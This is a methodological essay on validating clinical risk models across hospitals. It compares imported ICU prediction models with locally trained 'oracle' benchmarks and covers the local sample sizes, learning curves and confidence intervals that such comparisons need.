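The two sepsis rows use the same pair of datasets in opposite directions. By the change in score, the eICU model transferred well and the MIMIC-IV model transferred badly, with a fall of 0.119. By the gap, they did about equally well, and the MIMIC-IV model came slightly closer to the local standard. The two measures differ because each model is the other's oracle, so home minus oracle has the same size in both directions but the opposite sign. If one site's patients are easier to predict, this raises the change in score for the model moved there and lowers it by the same amount for the model moved away.

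For kidney injury, the model trained on AUMCdb scored 0.210 lower on eICU than on AUMCdb, and nearly all of that drop was the gap between it and the local model. The model trained on MIMIC-IV scored as well on AUMCdb as on MIMIC-IV. This time the usual reading, that the model transferred well, was correct, because the local model did no better.

The tables for gated recurrent networks contain 36 transfers (three outcomes, with twelve ordered pairs of datasets for each). AUROC fell in 34 of them, and home minus oracle accounted for more than half of the fall in only five of those. In this study, a fall in AUROC therefore usually meant that the model was worse than a local one. The average gap between the oracle and the transferred model was 0.093, and so was the average fall, because home minus oracle cancels out when every pair appears in both directions. A single validation study covers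 only one direction, so the difference does not cancel.

### Evidence from other comparisons

Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, trained sepsis models on three of the same datasets, using their own data processing and other types of network. Their convolutional network trained on eICU scored 0.702 on eICU and 0.689 on HiRID, a fall of 0.013 that would count as stable in many validation studies. The same type of network trained on HiRID scored 0.748 on HiRID, so the gap between the locally trained model and the eICU model was 0.059. For the two other types of network, the falls were 0.042 and 0.054, and the gaps were 0.106 and 0.073. The gap was larger than the fall for all three types, though only the convolutional network's score was close to steady.

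Tranchellini and colleagues also compared 48 measurements that change over time across the datasets. Seven differed between eICU and MIMIC-IV with a medium or large effect size, compared with 16 between eICU and HiRID and 18 between MIMIC-IV and HiRID. The gaps in Rockenschaub and colleagues' tables follow the same pattern, ranging from 0.02 to 0.05 between the two American datasets and from 0.05 to 0.24 between HiRID and the American datasets. This is some evidence that the gap reflects real differences between sites, although even the most similar pair had a sepsis gap of 0.05.

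An oracle score also shows how much the imported model could gain from better training. When Rockenschaub and colleagues trained on three datasets together and tested on the fourth, the average gap was 0.045, about half the average for models trained on one dataset. For sepsis on MIMIC-IV, the combined model scored 0.787, compared with 0.764 for the eICU model and 0.816 for the local one.

They also tried five training methods designed to make models work at new sites. One method, VREx, penalizes a model for doing better on some training datasets than on others. It raised the AUROC for kidney injury on HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754, which closed about half of the gap to the local model's 0.826. But on eICU it lowered the AUROC from 0.804 to 0.656. None of the five methods consistently beat ordinary training.

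### How to run the comparison

A hospital with enough patients can compare an imported model with a local one in five steps.

1. Fix the cohort, the outcome and the scoring rule before training anything, and use the same definitions at both sites. A small difference in a definition can matter a great deal. Rockenschaub and colleagues counted sepsis in 6.6% of HiRID's eligible stays, whereas an earlier study had found it in as many as 37%. They suspect that the figures differ because they required at least three days of antibiotic treatment and the earlier study did not. Identical rules can still select different kinds of patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues left out of the mortality task everyone who died or left intensive care within 30 hours. This kept 69% of the stays in MIMIC-IV but 51% of those in AUMCdb, where stays were shorter.

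2. Split the external site's data by patient, so that nobody contributes to both the training and the test data. MIMIC-IV has 75,652 stays from 53,090 patients, so many patients appear more than once. If one of a patient's stays is in the training data and another is in the test data, the local model has already seen that patient. The imported model has not, and the gap comes out too large. It is also possible to split by date, as Tranchellini and colleagues did, which tests the local model on later patients and is closer to how a hospital would use it.

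3. Train the local model with the same features and as much tuning as the imported model received. A carelessly trained local model makes the imported one look better than it is. Choose the settings by cross-validation within the training data, because choosing them by their results on the test patients inflates the oracle score.

4. Score both models on the same test patients and subtract. For a confidence interval, draw a new sample of the test patients with replacement many times over and recalculate both scores and their difference each time. An unusually easy sample raises both scores, so the interval for the difference is often narrower than the two separate intervals would suggest. It is worth repeating the training as well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran their whole comparison of image recognition methods three times with new random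 settings and data splits, since one method can beat another through a lucky search.

5. Report the home, transfer and oracle scores together, with the number of patients and outcomes behind each. The gap alone shows whether a local model would rank patients better. Readers need the home score as well to see how the site's patients affected the result.

The gap can be negative. For kidney injury on AUMCdb, the temporal convolutional network trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.907 and the local one 0.887. MIMIC-IV had 66,032 eligible stays for this outcome and AUMCdb had 20,290, so the imported model may have learned more from its larger dataset. Rockenschaub and colleagues describe the oracle as an upper boundary only "given a sufficiently large sample", and in their study models trained on all four datasets sometimes beat it. A gap near zero or below it means that the imported model is at least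 about as good as the local one, but a better model may still exist.

### Which local model to train

The size of the gap, and sometimes its sign, depends on the type of local model. For kidney injury, the gated recurrent network trained on eICU scored 0.848 on MIMIC-IV. The three types of network trained on MIMIC-IV scored as follows.

| Local model on MIMIC-IV | Oracle score | Gap to the imported model |
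|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.780 | −0.068 |
| Gated recurrent network | 0.876 | 0.028 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.888 | 0.040 |

A hospital that tried only a transformer would have concluded that the imported model was clearly better than anything it could train itself.

If the local model is of the same type as the imported one, the gap in performance between them estimates how much is lost by training that type of model on another site's patients. This is usually the fairer test of whether the model transfers. The local model can instead be the best one the hospital can build, in which case the gap estimates how much performance the hospital loses by importing. That is closer to the practical question, but the gap then includes any advantage of a newer or more flexible method, which the method might also have had at the development site.

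The type of model also matters because the gap between two sites can depend on it. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared models that predict death, length of stay and readmission across a European university hospital and MIMIC-IV. Simpler models, such as logistic regression, transferred more reliably than complex ones, such as neural networks, which often overfitted to local patterns and needed large local datasets to be effective. The same two hospitals could therefore have a small gap with logistic regression and a large one with neural networks.

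There is a similar choice about which features to give the local model. At the third hospital in the worked example, the imported model was exactly right and had an AUROC of 0.70. Suppose this hospital also runs another test, whose result is unrelated to age and the blood marker and has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 0.6. A local model that includes the test reaches an AUROC of Φ(√((0.75² + 0.6²) / 2)) ≈ 0.75, by the formula for the best local score. The gap between the local and imported models is then 0.05, the same as at the second hospital, where the imported weights were wrong.

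The third hospital needs to add the test to the model but can keep the weights for age and the marker, whereas the second hospital needs new weights.

Training two local models would distinguish these cases. One uses only the imported model's features, and the other uses everything the hospital records. At the third hospital, the model restricted to age and the marker would score 0.70, so the whole gap of 0.05 comes from the extra test. At the second hospital, the restricted model would already score 0.81.

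A hospital can't train the restricted model if the vendor doesn't disclose which features its product uses. It can then compare the product only with the best model it can build, and it won't know how much of any gap comes from the difference in features. If the hospital doesn't record one of the imported model's features and has to fill in a typical value for everyone, part of the gap comes from the missing information. The imported model might do considerably better than its transfer score indicates if the hospital started recording that feature.

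### What the gap can't isolate

A gap shows that the imported model ranks patients less accurately than the local one, but there are several possible reasons. In the sepsis example, one possible reason is that the definition of sepsis differed between datasets. In MIMIC-IV, Rockenschaub and colleagues identified suspected infections by antibiotics together with a culture (a laboratory test that grows bacteria from a sample). eICU had no reliable culture data, so there they used antibiotics alone.

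The eICU model was therefore trained to predict a slightly different event from the one it was tested on, while the MIMIC-IV model was trained and tested on the same definition. This may account for some of the 0.055 gap between them. The definition could also contribute to the 0.075 by which sepsis was easier to predict on MIMIC-IV, because patients with both antibiotics and a culture may be easier to recognize than patients with antibiotics alone. One could test how much the definition affects the 0.055 gap by relabeling the MIMIC-IV patients by antibiotics alone, retraining the local model on the new labels, and comparing the two models again. If the gap shrank a lot, the difference in definitions would explain much of it.

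Differences in recording may matter for kidney injury too. Doctors diagnose it partly from low urine output. HiRID records the rate of urine output directly, whereas for the other datasets the researchers calculated it from volumes and the time between measurements. In the tables for gated recurrent networks, the average gap for kidney injury was 0.18 when HiRID was one of the two datasets and 0.07 when it was not. For death, the averages were 0.09 and 0.04. HiRID's patients and treatments probably also differ from those in the other datasets, but the increase with HiRID was much larger for kidney injury than for death, which suggests that recording played some part.

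A local model can also score higher in ways that don't help anyone. Rockenschaub and colleagues give the example of a hospital where doctors order a fixed set of tests whenever they suspect an infection. A model trained there may learn to predict infection from the fact that those tests were ordered. The networks in their study could do this to some degree because their inputs marked which values were missing. Such a model scores well at its own hospital and worse elsewhere, which creates a gap, but its predictions partly repeat what doctors already suspect. A hospital that replaced an imported model to close this kind of gap might get a higher AUROC without getting warnings much earlier.

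Some outcomes depend even more directly on local practice. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive or routine care in several future periods. The models, built from a database covering many institutions, did much worse at a single hospital. The researchers then built new models for that hospital with the same method and data elements, and these performed excellently.

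According to the researchers, this is probably because where a child receives care depends on the number of free intensive care beds, staffing and local protocols. The models from the large database might have assessed the children's illnesses quite well but still predicted their place of care poorly. Finding out would require testing both sets of models on an outcome that depends less on the hospital, such as death.

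A different patient mix can also produce a gap by itself if the model's form is too simple, as in the example with fever and low temperature. A small development dataset can have a similar effect, since an imported model trained on a few hundred patients would fall short of a well-trained local model even if the two hospitals were identical. In the tables for gated recurrent networks, for example, the mortality model trained on AUMCdb had a gap of 0.113 on HiRID, and the one trained on eICU had a gap of 0.059. AUMCdb had 10,535 eligible stays for this outcome and eICU had 113,382. The AUMCdb model could have done worse because of its smaller dataset or because its patients differed more from HiRID's.

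Home minus oracle also combines the effect of case mix with differences in how accurately each site records its data, how hard its version of the outcome is to predict, and how many patients it had for training. It is reasonable to call it the part of the fall that the imported model didn't cause, but the three scores aren't enough to attribute all of it to case mix.

### Where the term comes from

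The word "oracle" comes from research on domain generalization, which aims to build models that work on data from sources not used in training. Each source is called a domain, such as a hospital or a style of image. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven collections of images and noticed that researchers often published results without explaining how they had chosen their models' settings. Choosing settings is hard because, by design, there are no data from the new domain to test them on.

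They tested three ways of choosing the model's settings. The first picks the settings that work best on held-out data from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that work best on the domains left out. The third, which they called the oracle, picks the settings that work best on data from the new domain. The model still learns only from the training domains, but the choice of settings uses information that wouldn't be available in practice.

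For this reason, they did not consider oracle selection a valid way to compare algorithms. They limited it to 20 looks at the new domain's data per algorithm and asked researchers to label such results clearly. Without a limit, they pointed out, one could train on the new domain and get a meaningless result. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses "oracle" in the same sense and avoids oracle selection because it leaks information from the test data.

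In a clinical validation, the oracle model is meant to be trained on data from the new site, because it is a benchmark and not a candidate for the algorithm that generalizes best. In a machine learning paper, "oracle" may mean either a model trained on the new site's data or one that only had its settings chosen there, so it is worth checking which is meant. If only the settings were chosen there, the score does not estimate what a locally trained model could achieve and may be well below it.

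The comparison with a locally trained model also exists in machine learning under other names. *WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets for testing models on new sources. In one dataset, models are trained to find tumors in tissue images from some hospitals and tested on images from another. Differences in how laboratories stain the tissue are probably the main obstacle. WILDS calls training and testing on the new source a test-to-test comparison. It defines this comparison but doesn't use it, and where feasible uses a mixed-to-test comparison instead, in which the training data combine the original sources with some data from the new one.

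Rockenschaub and colleagues trained some models on the external site's patients alone and others on those patients plus patients from other hospitals, and called both oracle settings. A mixed model can draw on the other hospitals' records when the external site has few patients.

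## How much local data the benchmark needs

An oracle score tends to underestimate the best AUROC a site could reach. The local model's weights are estimated from a limited number of patients, so they contain random errors that lower its AUROC, just as an imported model's wrong weights do. At a small hospital, both models can rank patients poorly and get the same AUROC, so comparing them would not reveal the imported model's poor performance.

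### Training on too few patients

In the formulas behind the worked example, an imported model's score depended on r, the correlation between its linear predictor and the true one. A local model has its own r, which approaches 1 as the number of training patients grows. Suppose a hospital fits a linear model with k predictors to n patients, and a share p of them have the outcome. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a standard large-sample approximation for linear discriminant analysis (a close relative of logistic regression) is:

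r² = (1 − k/n) × D² / (D² + k/(np(1 − p)))

D², the quantity b′Sb from the formula for the best local score, measures how far apart the patients with and without the outcome lie. To find the weights, the method estimates the difference between the two groups' averages on each predictor. If each predictor has a standard deviation of 1, each estimate has a random error with variance 1/(np(1 − p)), and the k variances add up in the denominator. The factor 1 − k/n accounts for the loss from also having to estimate how the predictors vary together.

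At the second hospital in the worked example, the best local score was 0.81 and the imported model scored 0.76, so the true gap is 0.05. Suppose both models use 50 predictors instead of two, 10% of patients have the outcome, and these scores stay the same. The table shows what the hospital would find on average.

| Training patients | With the outcome | Local score on new patients | Gap | Local score on its own training patients | Gap |
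|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 0.74 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

With 500 training patients, the local model does worse than the imported one. The hospital would be right to prefer the imported model for now, but this result doesn't show that the imported model's weights suit the local patients. At about 770 patients the two models tie, which makes the imported model look as good as any model could be.

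The low scores in the upper rows come from overfitting. Analysts usually guard against it by penalizing large weights or limiting the model's complexity. But with few patients, the penalty may have to be so strong that it shrinks the weights of important predictors to almost nothing. The model then underfits, which also lowers the oracle score. Both overfitting and underfitting therefore make the gap too small.

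Testing the local model on the patients it was trained on has the opposite effect. With 500 patients, it scores 0.89, above the 0.81 that even a perfect model would reach on new patients.

### Correcting for overfitting

A separate test set avoids this problem, but a small hospital may have too few patients to set some aside. Cross-validation uses every patient for both training and testing. The hospital scores the imported model, unchanged, on the same held-out groups as the local models and averages the differences. With ten groups, each local model is trained on only 90% of the patients, so the oracle score is slightly low. If each group contains only a few patients with the outcome, the result also depends on how patients were assigned to groups, and repeating the procedure with new random groups helps.

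The bootstrap is an alternative that trains on the full number of patients:

1. Train the local model on all patients and score it on the same patients.
2. Draw a sample of the same size with replacement, so that some patients appear more than once and others not at all. Train a new model on this sample, and score it both on the sample and on the original patients. The difference between these two scores is called the optimism.
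3. Repeat step 2 a few hundred times and subtract the average optimism from the score in step 1.

If a local model scores 0.85 on the patients it was trained on and the average optimism is 0.08, its corrected score is 0.77. This is directly comparable with the imported model's score on all the patients, which needs no correction.

Both methods work only if the analyst repeats every step that used the outcomes, including the choice of predictors and settings. An analyst who picks the ten most promising predictors from all the data and cross-validates only the final fit will get an inflated score. Neither method makes up for a small training set. The corrected 0.77 estimates how well this particular local model would do on new patients, and it is still 0.04 below what the site's best model could achieve.

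### Adding other hospitals' patients

When there are few local patients, a mixed model like those Rockenschaub and colleagues trained on all four datasets can be a better benchmark. The clearest benefit was for sepsis on AUMCdb, where only 764 stays involved sepsis and about 490 were available for training. The table gives the AUROC on AUMCdb's test patients.

| Type of network | Trained on the other three datasets | Trained on AUMCdb alone | Trained on all four |
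|---|---|---|---|
| Gated recurrent network | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.808 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.764 | 0.780 | 0.811 |
| Transformer | 0.717 | 0.769 | 0.805 |

Among the gated recurrent networks, the one trained on all four datasets scored 0.066 higher than the one trained only on the three non-local datasets. The oracle gap for the imported network was only 0.011, so the comparison with the local benchmark left out most of the possible improvement. Most readers would take such a small gap as a sign that the imported network was close to the best possible.

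For death in intensive care, the differences were much smaller. The gated recurrent network trained on all four datasets scored 0.842 on AUMCdb, against 0.839 for the local network, and 0.864 on HiRID, against 0.859. With about 330 deaths among AUMCdb's test patients and 220 among HiRID's, chance could easily produce differences of this size. On the two larger datasets, the extra data made no difference or lowered the score slightly. Extra data can also reduce performance somewhat, as it did for kidney injury on HiRID, which records urine output differently from the other datasets. The combined network scored 0.815 there, and the local one 0.826.

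A hospital with access to outside records can therefore train both kinds of model, compare them by cross-validation within the training data, and use the better one as its benchmark.

### When local models catch up

Several research groups have measured how many patients a locally trained model needs to match one that uses data from other hospitals. Their answers range from about a hundred to more than ten thousand.

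An early study found that local models needed many patients to match a model trained at other hospitals. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, used 50,106 stays at 46 of the American hospitals in eICU. They trained a logistic regression with 82 features to predict death in hospital, using data from half of the hospitals. At the largest of the remaining hospitals, they set aside 500 patients for testing and trained local models on the other patients, adding 200 at a time. They repeated this 50 times with the patients reshuffled and averaged the results.

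The imported model had an AUROC of 0.849. The local model started at 0.614 and reached 0.796 with 2,400 patients, still 0.053 below the imported model. The pattern was similar at two other hospitals. Johnson and colleagues had expected the local model to overtake the imported one, and thought it would have kept improving with more patients. The conditions favored the imported model. It came from many hospitals in the same country, all in the same remote monitoring program, and 2,400 patients are not many for a local model with 82 features.

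Local models did much better in Dresden. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* drew on the records of 25,062 intensive care patients at the city's university hospital. The researchers trained models with 28 features on between 250 and 16,000 of these patients. They compared each one with a model trained on the same patients plus 55,832 from MIMIC-IV. For predicting death, the model trained only on Dresden patients pulled ahead at these points:

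| Type of model | Local patients | Approximate deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 | 30 |
| Additive model (a separate curve for each feature) | 1,250 | 70 |
| Boosted trees | 4,250 | 240 |

Results for length of stay and readmission were very similar. At 500 patients, Dresden's records made up less than 1% of the combined training data, so the combined model was in effect an imported model. Simply pooling the records is a weak way to use outside data when local patients are so outnumbered. A method that gave the local patients more weight might have stayed ahead for longer.

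The two hospitals also recorded some features differently. Dresden probably entered 21%, the oxygen content of room air, for patients who were not on a ventilator. The average oxygen concentration was 31% there and 55% in MIMIC-IV. Models trained on MIMIC-IV associated lower concentrations with a higher risk of death, whereas those trained on Dresden data associated them with a lower risk. Adding thousands of MIMIC-IV patients to the training data therefore gave the combined model an association that was false in Dresden.

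### Outcomes that depend on local practice

A local model can catch up especially fast when the outcome depends on practices that differ between hospitals. In the Dresden study, boosted trees trained on MIMIC-IV to predict a stay of at least seven days scored 0.784 on MIMIC-IV data but 0.583 in Dresden, where the best local model scored 0.737. Length of stay depends partly on a hospital's discharge habits, and the researchers suspect that these differ fundamentally between the two hospitals.

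The most extreme case is in *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index*, which tested models that predict children's need for intensive care. The models trained on a database of many hospitals had AUROCs of 0.946 to 0.948 in a simulated children's hospital made up of patients from that database. At a real children's hospital in Washington, their AUROCs were between 0.493 and 0.545. The local models, trained on about three quarters of that hospital's 26,401 admissions, had AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.944.

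The hospital has rules that the other hospitals may not share. For example, every child under three who needs continuous medication to open the airways goes to intensive care, and so does every patient who needs hourly neurological checks. Medications and coma scores mattered more in the local models than in the imported ones, which fits the researchers' explanation that local practice caused the failure.

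It may not be the whole explanation. A score near 0.5 means the imported models did no better than chance, even though very sick children presumably go to intensive care everywhere. An error in matching the hospital's data to the models' inputs could produce the same result, and the study doesn't rule this out. The researchers also tested the imported models on all the admissions but the local ones on only 3,018, so the difference between their scores isn't an exact oracle gap, though at around 0.4 it is large enough that this hardly matters.

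### Models adjusted to local data

Some studies also train the imported model on local patients, which makes it harder for a purely local model to outperform. In *Using Domain Adaptation and Inductive Transfer Learning to Improve Patient Outcome Prediction*, Mutnuri, Stelfox and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on patients from 15 intensive care units in Alberta, Canada. They then adjusted the networks to MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV, using between 1% and 100% of about 25,000 training patients. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design from scratch on the same Boston patients.

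For death within 30 days, the adjusted network did better with up to 50% of the patients (about 12,600), and the network trained from scratch did better with 75% (about 18,900) or more. The adjusted network's advantage was small even at 1% (about 250 patients), where its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of deaths and survivors classified correctly) was 0.674, compared with 0.664 for the other network. For kidney injury at 1%, the adjusted network did worse than both the network trained from scratch and a local logistic regression. Mutnuri and colleagues also found that logistic regression often had a higher AUROC than the adjusted networks, so a comparison by AUROC might have put the crossover at a different number of patients.

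The largest of these comparisons, *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025), used nine databases with 400,000 patients in total. Its models, mainly boosted trees, predicted kidney injury, circulatory failure, and blood levels of lactate and creatinine. For each database, the paper compared three models as the number of local patients grew: one trained only on other databases, the same model refitted with the local patients, and one trained on the local patients alone.

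With very few local patients, the unchanged outside model did best. With more, the refitted model did best, and eventually the local model did at least as well without any outside data. For five of the six main databases, a local model needed about 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match the unchanged outside model, at which point the oracle gap is zero. The outside data stopped helping at about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. The upper end of that range is partly extrapolation, because Londschien and colleagues extended the curves beyond the patients they had, and several of the databases have far fewer than 50,000.

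The number of local patients needed was much lower for a database from a Chinese children's hospital. The outside data came almost entirely from adults, and about 100 local patients were enough to train a model that predicted lactate or creatinine as well as one trained on the outside data.

| Comparison | Model that drew on outside data | Local patients needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Unchanged model from similar hospitals | More than 2,400 |
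| Dresden study | Model trained on local and MIMIC-IV patients | 500 to 4,250 |
| Mutnuri and colleagues | Canadian network adjusted to local patients | 12,600 to 18,900 |
| Londschien and colleagues, five main databases | Unchanged model from other databases | 1,500 to 15,000 |
| Londschien and colleagues, children's hospital | Unchanged model from other databases | About 100 |

These numbers depend on how similar the hospitals are, how flexible the local model is, and whether the outside model is allowed to learn from local patients. They are also imprecise, because the local model is improving slowly by the time it matches the outside model. Londschien and colleagues found that a training method that reduced the outside model's error on MIMIC-III by only about 1% roughly doubled the number of local patients needed to match it. I would use the table to judge whether a benchmark is plausible,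 not as a threshold. If an adult intensive care unit trains boosted trees on 800 patients and finds no gap, the most likely explanation is that it had too few patients.

### Drawing a learning curve

A hospital can check this on its own data by drawing a learning curve, which plots the local model's score against the number of training patients. Londschien and colleagues drew random subsets of 25, 35, 50 and more patients, up to the full training set. They trained a model on each subset, chose its settings by five-fold cross-validation within the subset, and scored it on a fixed test set. They repeated this with 20 random draws and plotted the median, because the score from a single small subset can be unusually high or low by chance. A horizontal line at the unchanged imported model's score shows the gap between the two models at every sample size.

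If the curve is still rising at the right-hand end, the hospital's gap is too small, and the gain from the last doubling of the data can be used to roughly estimate the shortfall. For a linear model, the distance to the best possible score roughly halves each time the number of patients doubles, so the remaining distance is about as large as the last gain. In the example with 50 predictors, going from 1,000 to 2,000 patients raises the local score from 0.770 to 0.789. Adding another 0.019 gives 0.808, close to the true best score of 0.812.

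A flat curve shows only that this type of model has stopped improving. In Dresden, logistic regression leveled off early. Boosted trees needed far more patients but ended up with one of the highest scores. Drawing curves for both a simple and a flexible model is therefore worthwhile. More flexible models may also approach their limit more slowly than the halving rule implies, which would make the estimate too low.

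### How precisely the test patients measure the gap

Even a well-trained local model gives an uncertain gap if there are few patients to test it on. The number of test patients with the outcome usually matters most, because they are the smaller group. With 100 of them among 1,000 test patients and an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.027, by a common formula. (The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way.)

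Both models face the same test patients, so their errors partly cancel when one subtracts the scores. If s is the standard error of each score and c is the correlation between the two scores across repeated samples of test patients, then:

Standard error of the gap = s × √(2(1 − c))

With s = 0.027 and c = 0.8, the standard error is 0.017. A gap of 0.055, as in the sepsis example, would have a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.09, which excludes zero. A gap of 0.02 would have an interval of about −0.01 to 0.05, so the imported model could be slightly better than the local one or clearly worse. If the hospital had tested the two models on separate groups of 1,000 patients, the standard error would have been 0.038, and the interval for even a gap of 0.055 would have included zero.

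The next table keeps the AUROC at 0.80, the correlation at 0.8 and the outcome's frequency at 10%.

| Test patients | With the outcome | Standard error of the gap | Smallest gap whose interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 0.024 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.017 | 0.03 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

A study has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of the size shown in the last column, so a hospital that wants to detect a gap of 0.02 would need well over 300 test patients with the outcome.

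In practice the correlation is unknown, but resampling the test patients, as described earlier, doesn't require it. Statisticians call this method a paired bootstrap because each patient is drawn together with both models' predictions. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. If the models make a new prediction every hour, the analyst should draw whole patients rather than single hours. Otherwise, a patient with 100 hours of data would count as 100 independent patients, and the interval would be far too narrow.

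This interval treats the local model as fixed, so it leaves out the variation that comes from which patients the model was trained on. Mutnuri and colleagues accounted for both sources of variation by drawing ten random training subsets and, for each, 100 bootstrap samples of the test patients. But they reported a separate interval for each model. With 1% of the data, these ran from 0.576 to 0.708 for the adjusted network and from 0.615 to 0.697 for the one trained from scratch. The second interval lies within the first, but judging which network was better requires an interval for the difference between them.

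### Planning the sample size

An old rule of thumb for developing a regression model asks for at least ten patients with the outcome per predictor. For 50 predictors and an outcome that affects 10% of patients, that means 5,000 patients. More recent guidance, which Richard Riley and colleagues published in 2019 and 2020, replaces the fixed ratio with a calculation. Its main criterion for limiting overfitting is:

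n = k / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

Here k is again the number of predictors. S is the factor by which one would have to multiply the model's weights to make its predictions accurate for new patients, and the guidance recommends aiming for 0.9. R² (the Cox–Snell version) measures how much the predictors are expected to explain, and one usually takes it from an earlier model of the same outcome. In the example with 50 predictors it is about 0.12, which gives roughly 3,500 patients, 350 of them with the outcome. The other criteria in the guidance require fewer patients in this case.

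The calculation is meant to give enough patients for a usable model, and a benchmark needs somewhat more. With 3,500 training patients, the local model would score 0.80 on average, and the hospital would measure a gap of 0.04 instead of 0.05. The formula also applies only to unpenalized regression, and no equally simple formula exists for boosted trees or neural networks. In Dresden, boosted trees needed more than eight times as many patients as logistic regression to make the outside data unnecessary, so a learning curve is a safer guide for such models.

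With a separate test set of 3,000 patients, the hospital in the example would need 6,500 in all. Ten-fold cross-validation would reduce this to about 3,900, since each local model could train on 3,500 of them. A unit with 1,000 eligible patients a year would need about four years of records, and its treatments may have changed over that time. Many hospitals have fewer patients than this. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* mentions limited data as an obstacle to retraining models locally, along with time and cost.

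The number of training patients needed falls in proportion to the number of predictors. If ten of the 50 carried nearly all the information, about 700 training patients would meet the same criterion. The hospital should choose those ten from published research or clinical knowledge, because choosing them by how well they predict the outcome in its own 700 patients would bring back much of the overfitting.

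## Separating patient mix from model error without a local model

A hospital with 300 past patients can't train a useful model with 50 predictors, but it can apply a published model to those patients and study the results. Statisticians have developed several methods for this, most of which need no new model and one of which needs only new weights for the published one.

### The spread of the linear predictor

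The easiest check is to calculate the linear predictor for each external patient, using the imported weights, and compare its standard deviation with the one at the development site. A larger standard deviation means that the new patients differ more on the characteristics that the model weights heavily, so the AUROC should rise if the weights are right. The check requires no outcome data and accounts for correlations between predictors. In the variant of the worked example where age and the marker were correlated, the standard deviation of the linear predictor was 18% higher within each outcome group than at the development hospital, although neither predictor varied more.

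The standard deviation of the linear predictor also gives a rough idea of what AUROC to expect. If a model is right, the log-odds rise by 1 for each unit of its linear predictor, and the one-predictor formula becomes Φ(SD/√2). Nieboer and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.80 for a head injury model at its development site. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.71, which matches the actual value there. The formula is less accurate for the clot model, whose standard deviation of about 1.45 gives 0.85, compared with an actual AUROC of 0.79 at its development site. Much of the spread in the clot model's linear predictor comes from one yes/no test, the D-dimer, so the linear predictor is far from normally distributed.

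Debray and colleagues also compare the average linear predictor between datasets. It was lower in their third external dataset than in the development data, so the model predicted fewer clots there, but clots were slightly more common (23% against 22%). They suspect that the model lacks an important predictor, which would explain why its predicted risks were too low.

An outside team needs the development site's patient records to calculate the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor there, so Debray and colleagues ask developers to publish both with every new model. If developers haven't done so, the team can approximate them from the published averages and correlations of the predictors. If the correlations are missing too, the team can use those from the external data, though this makes the two sites look more alike than they are.

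### Guessing which site a patient came from

Debray and colleagues' other tool is a membership model, a logistic regression that uses a patient's predictors and outcome to estimate the probability that the patient came from the development site. Its c-statistic measures how different the development and validation patients are. A value of 0.5 means that the variables in the model don't distinguish the two groups, and a value near 1 means that the groups hardly overlap.

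The membership model scored 0.56, 0.71 and 0.68 on the three external clot datasets. The first score is the main reason for treating that validation as a test of reproducibility. The other two show that the patients differed from those in the development data, but not whether the difference made them easier to rank by risk. The clot model's AUROC rose more in the third dataset than in the second, even though the second was slightly easier to tell apart from the development data.

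A simple membership model can also miss the difference that affects the AUROC most. Suppose two hospitals have the same average age, average marker value and outcome frequency, but patients at one vary 25% more. A logistic regression with a single weight per predictor compares only averages, so it scores 0.5. With squared terms added, the model can pick out patients with extreme values and scores about 0.61. To detect that age affects the outcome differently at the two sites, it would also need an interaction term between age and the outcome. Each extra term raises the risk of overfitting, which makes the sites look more different than they are.

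### The model-based c-statistic

Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed two benchmark values for separating a case-mix effect from wrong coefficients. One is the model-based c-statistic, the AUROC that the imported model would have at the external site if its predicted risks were exactly right there. An analyst can calculate it by simulation:

1. Calculate the predicted risk of every external patient.
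2. Give each patient an invented outcome at random, with that probability. A patient with a risk of 30% gets the outcome in about 30% of the draws.
3. Calculate the AUROC of the predicted risks against the invented outcomes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 100 times and average the results.

The result depends only on the distribution of predicted risks, not on the real outcomes. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021) gives a formula for the AUROC based on that distribution and suggests interpreting the AUROC as a measure of how spread out the risks are. Ushio and colleagues' formula for the best possible AUROC also works here, with predicted risks in place of true ones.

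On the first hypothetical ward, where the predicted risks of 10% and 50% were right, the model-based value equals the actual AUROC of 0.74. If the model makes the same predictions but the true risks are 20% and 40%, the model-based value stays at 0.74 while the actual AUROC falls to 0.62. The shortfall of 0.12 correctly indicates a problem with the model. But the model still ranks the two groups in the right order, and no other model using the same information could have an AUROC above 0.62.

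### The refitted model

The other benchmark is the AUROC of the same model after refitting. The analyst keeps the imported model's predictors and form, estimates new weights from the external patients, and scores the refitted model on them. This approach is the forerunner of the oracle model. It differs mainly in that the refitted model can't use new features or a more flexible form, and that analysts often test it on the same patients it was fitted to, which inflates its AUROC.

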